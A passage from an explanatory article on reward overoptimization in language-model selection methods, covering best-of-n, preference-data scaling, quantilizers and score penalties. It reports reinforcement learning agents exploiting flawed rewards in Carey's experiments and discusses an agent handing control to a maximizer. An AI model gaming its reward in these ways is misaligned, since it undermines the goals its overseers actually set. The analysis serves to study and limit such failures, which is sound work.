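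The harm from selecting harder depends on more than the tail of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful, and they attribute the difference to the tail. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) gives an example in which large errors coincide with low true values and a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster.

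The true result can also recover after a downturn as n grows. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 if its score is between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The winner's expected value is 0.09 at n = 1, 0.72 at n = 20, 0.32 at n = 200 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. This example has two, so the theorem is too strong as stated. Its conclusion does hold if the average true value at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises.

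### How much selection the preference data can support

Since more comparisons make a better proxy, the amount of useful selection should grow with the data. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*: with M comparisons, the achievable gain grows like √(min{log M, K}). In their model, true values are normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given question. They prove that

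gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits. The first is the familiar σ√(2K), which holds however good the data are. The second depends on how many answers are compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so the expected value of each of those is the average. Even a perfect selector can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers among the 2M, or take an average one. The second limit then follows from the argument that bounded m_n by √(2 log n).

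Aouad and colleagues also show how to achieve a gain of this order. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which is enough to rank them all. The square root halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

If the law is right, K should grow with log M, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%.

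The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls, because its proxy is each answer's expected true value given the data, and selecting harder on that never lowers the expected result. The theory also assumes that data on some answers give no information about others, which is unrealistic because reward models are useful for their ability to generalize to new answers.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192. For each M, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n, then fitted these maximums with a straight line in √(log M). The R² (the share of variation the fit explains) was about 0.95 to 0.99. This held with both clean and noisy labels, and for both best-of-n and a method that approximates reinforcement learning.

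The evidence for that exact formula is weaker than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and clean labels, √(log M) fitted with an R² of 0.992 and log M with 0.990. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The fits are close because the two are nearly linear functions of each other over the range tested. Their predictions differ more beyond that range. Another hundredfold increase in data would add 59% of the gain already seen if √(log M) is right, and 74% if log M is. With clean labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. All the labels came from the gold model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

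## Can limits on selection keep proxy error in check?

Selecting less strictly can limit the damage from a flawed proxy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made this idea precise in a 2016 paper and named the resulting agents quantilizers. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to a base distribution. A 10% quantilizer, for example, takes a random action from the top 10%. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. The utility estimate then steers the agent towards good results, while the base distribution keeps it close to what people actually do.

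### The guarantee

Let p(a) be the probability of an action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction q become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. So Q(a) is at most p(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that the utility estimate leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ p(a) c(a)/q = E_p[c]/q.

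If human-like actions cause $100 of hidden damage on average, a 10% quantilizer causes at most $1,000 on average. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the damage is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility, as measured by the estimate, of all rules that keep the average of every possible non-negative cost to at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a cost that fell only on that action would exceed this limit. The rule therefore has to cap every action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the most estimated utility possible under this cap because it gives the action with the highest estimated utility as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the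 probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative and that nothing else is known about where they fall. Someone who knew that the very highest scores were mostly errors could do better by discarding them too.

The best q depends on the average hidden harm under the base distribution. Suppose scores are standard normal, true value equals score minus hidden harm, and the average hidden harm under the base distribution is 0.05.

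| q | Expected score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The guarantee is best at about q = 10%. If the average hidden cost were only 0.001, the best q would be about 0.3%, with a guaranteed true value of 2.72. To choose q, developers would therefore need at least a rough estimate of the average hidden cost, which is hard to measure because it is hidden.

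### Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee

Best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely as in a single draw, so by the same proof it raises the expected hidden cost by at most a factor of n. Best-of-10 and a 10% quantilizer are natural to compare because this bound is a factor of 10 for both.

| Method (standard normal scores) | Largest increase in any output's probability | Expected score | K (nats) |
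|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 times | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 10% quantilizer | 10 times | 1.75 | 2.30 |
| 24.6% quantilizer | 4.1 times | 1.28 | 1.40 |

The 10% quantilizer scores higher than best-of-10 because it multiplies the probability of every output in the top 10% by 10, while best-of-10 reaches that factor only at the very top. But best-of-10 gains more score per nat of KL divergence. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 scores only 1.28.

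A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N candidates and picking one at random from the k highest-scoring. Each candidate then has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so no output becomes more than N/k times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-n is the special case k = 1.

### Why a cap on the ratio is safer than a cap on K

Because K is an average, it can be small even when the probability ratio is enormous for outputs that are rare enough. Suppose one base output in a trillion is a disaster that costs a trillion dollars, so the expected cost is one dollar. A training method that raised the chance of disaster to one in a thousand would have a K of only 0.02 nats but an expected cost of a billion dollars. A 10% quantilizer has a K more than a hundred times larger, but its expected cost is at most ten dollars.

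The cap protects against heavy-tailed costs as long as their average under the base distribution is finite, but it doesn't guarantee that selection improves on a random draw. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 gets an enormous random error, and the best of 10,000 is no better than a random draw. A 1% quantilizer achieves an expected true value of 2.43 there, slightly more than best-of-n's peak of 2.28. A 0.1% quantilizer picks only candidates with the enormous errors, so it is also no better than a random draw.

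### Where the guarantee is weak

A quantilizer can make disasters more common if the base distribution contains them. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 human-like actions could happen once in 100 under a 1% quantilizer.

MIRI also warns about settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions gain 1,000 and the other half lose 1,000, for reasons that the utility estimate misses. The base distribution breaks even on average, but the hidden cost counts only the losses and averages 500. The guarantee therefore allows a 50% quantilizer to lose 1,000 every time, since it may keep all the bad actions and none of the good ones that offset them.

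Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's protection. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin flip. A 50% quantilizer at most doubles the probability of either choice. But over 20 minutes it can raise the probability of a particular sequence of trades from about one in a million to certainty. If the harms from separate trades add up, the total expected harm at most doubles. If the harm depends on the whole sequence, as it would if another computer read the trades as instructions, the expected harm can rise by a factor of about a million. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that selects word by word instead of scoring whole answers.

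Quantilizing whole sequences restores the original cap but loses most of the gain. With 100 independent choices and standard normal scores, a separate 10% quantilizer for each choice gains 175 in total, while a single 10% quantilizer over the whole sequence gains 17.5.

### Carey's analysis and experiments

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee. He splits an action's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. Human demonstrations form the base distribution, and their implicit reward averages at least −k. The answer depends on how good or bad I can be:

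- If I can be arbitrarily bad but never above some limit c, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its expected performance is at least E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.
- If I can be arbitrarily good but never below −c, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing U or imitating the demonstrations.
- If I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

When c = 0, the first case is the same as Taylor's assumption. The last case is a more extreme version of the example with gains and losses of 1,000, and it seems the most realistic for an AI with wide influence. Taylor's assumption is more plausible for narrow tasks, where the main worry is that the agent will do something destructive.

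Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive to a finish line but was rewarded for moving to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the agent was rewarded with the game score, but the designer didn't want it to use the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to copy the demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward.

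The reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaws in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those, Video Pinball, was the only task that met Taylor's assumption, so the theorem was a poor guide to where quantilizing would help. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of demonstrations was about 38 runs in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

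### Are quantilizers just optimizers?

As q shrinks towards zero, a quantilizer picks the best action that the base distribution allows, and the limit of 1/q on the increase in cost grows too large to be useful. Some critics argue that quantilizers are optimizers in practice even before that point. If the base distribution resembles a random choice of computer programs, a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of about 2^(−n). A quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) then does about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to strategies of at most n bits, give or take a constant. If q is one in a million, n is about 20. A short strategy can still be dangerous, because it might start a program that searches for a better one.

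A related worry is that an agent with modest aims might build a maximizer to achieve them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if such plans are rare in the base distribution. If one human-like plan in 10,000 hands control to a maximizer, a 10% quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. The critics' equivalence also depends on a base distribution that resembles random programs. If the base distribution consists of human-like actions, a harmful strategy can have a short description and still be extremely rare. An optimizer with a short output could choose that strategy every time, whereas a quantilizer would choose it at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

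These replies work for moderate values of q but not for tiny ones. A 0.01% quantilizer could hand control to a maximizer every time. Finding plans that a human would think of once in a billion attempts requires a q of about one in a billion, which permits a billionfold increase in hidden harm. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than the base distribution is enough. *Quantilization*, a page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for an agent that imitates people in the world, but a developer who can sample from a language model can implement the selection rule in a few lines of code.

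### Finding the best n

The simplest remedy for overoptimization in best-of-n is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find it. The algorithm converts proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1 and estimates r(u), the average true reward at each percentile. Since the winner's percentile has density n u^(n−1), the expected true reward is the integral of r(u) n u^(n−1). Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

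∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n log u is positive only for u above e^(−1/n), which for n = 100 is roughly the top 1%. Raising n therefore helps as long as the outputs in about the top 1/n are truly better than those just below.

HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of outputs, perhaps from human judges or a more expensive model. The sample must include enough outputs from the top 0.1% to show whether n = 1,000 is too high, which means scoring many thousands of outputs. The algorithm also relies on the true reward having a single turning point, so it can return the wrong n if the true reward falls and then recovers.

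The same algorithm can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and for large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy match the true reward except in the top 5% of answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower true rewards. Soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. But only soft best-of-n was tuned, and some of the gain would disappear if ordinary best-of-n could also stop at its best n.

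Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Averaging the best-of-n density over the random n gives the winner's percentile a density of

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u−1)).

This is very close to an exponential curve, which achieves the highest average percentile for a given K. At the same average percentile, their values of K differ by less than 0.007 nats. When scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson can therefore imitate reinforcement learning with a penalty on K, without training. The density never exceeds μ + 1, so the expected hidden cost grows by at most a factor equal to the average number of candidates. But the method still overoptimizes if μ is too large, and choosing μ requires the same true rewards as choosing n.

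### Drawing more candidates without selecting harder

Developers may want to draw more candidates without worrying about passing the peak in true quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes drawing N candidates and picking at random from the top N/M, for a fixed M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, but the paper derives it from a different problem, that of maximizing the proxy score with a penalty on outputs that become more than M times as likely as under the base model.

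They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random one from the base distribution. Let ε be the chance that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better, and let N be the number of candidates drawn. They prove that the shortfall in win rate relative to any target distribution is at most a constant times the sum of Mε, 1/N and a term measuring how much the target relies on outputs that it makes more than M times as likely as the base distribution does. Drawing more candidates shrinks only the 1/N term.

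For ordinary best-of-n, the term for proxy error is Nε log(1/ε), which grows with N. If the proxy misorders one pair in 100 (ε = 0.01), this term exceeds 1, the highest possible win rate, once N reaches 22 (ignoring the constant). The corresponding term for the regularized method is Mε, which stays at 0.1 when M = 10, however many candidates the developer draws. But if the proxy misorders one pair in four, Mε reaches 1 at M = 4, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

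Choosing M still requires some knowledge of the proxy's errors. Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for win rate, and they expect it to remain the dominant method where developers don't need protection against a large N. Their paper is purely theoretical. Win rate also counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally, as a single loss. Taylor's guarantee, which limits the increase in expected harm to a factor of M, is more relevant to disasters.

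An earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2025) also keeps performance from falling as N grows, by penalizing the average squared probability ratio. Sriraman and Block show that its win rate can be much lower than that of their own method.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Developers can also change the scores instead of the selection rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) reports that calibrating the ensemble's weights makes it more robust.

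In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward and pick the answer with the highest adjusted score. Shrinkage has a similar effect when some scores are noisier than others.

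Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
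| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues say that performance kept improving with N, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder tests, using the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, worked better than using the reward model's scores at all.

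Part of the penalty's gain may come from catching answers in the wrong format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was wrong and ignored the formatting instructions. The penalty moved it down to 996th place, and Yu and colleagues think the missing format was the likely reason. It isn't clear how much the penalty would help with wrong answers in the right format.

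The method needs typical answers to a set of training prompts, without labels, and a weight for the penalty. The right weight depends on how reliable the reward model is. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but led to slightly fewer correct answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to larger predictors also predicting the features of unfamiliar answers well.

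Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, so penalizing it can miss a wrong answer in a familiar style and may rank a correct answer that uses an unusual method below a worse one.
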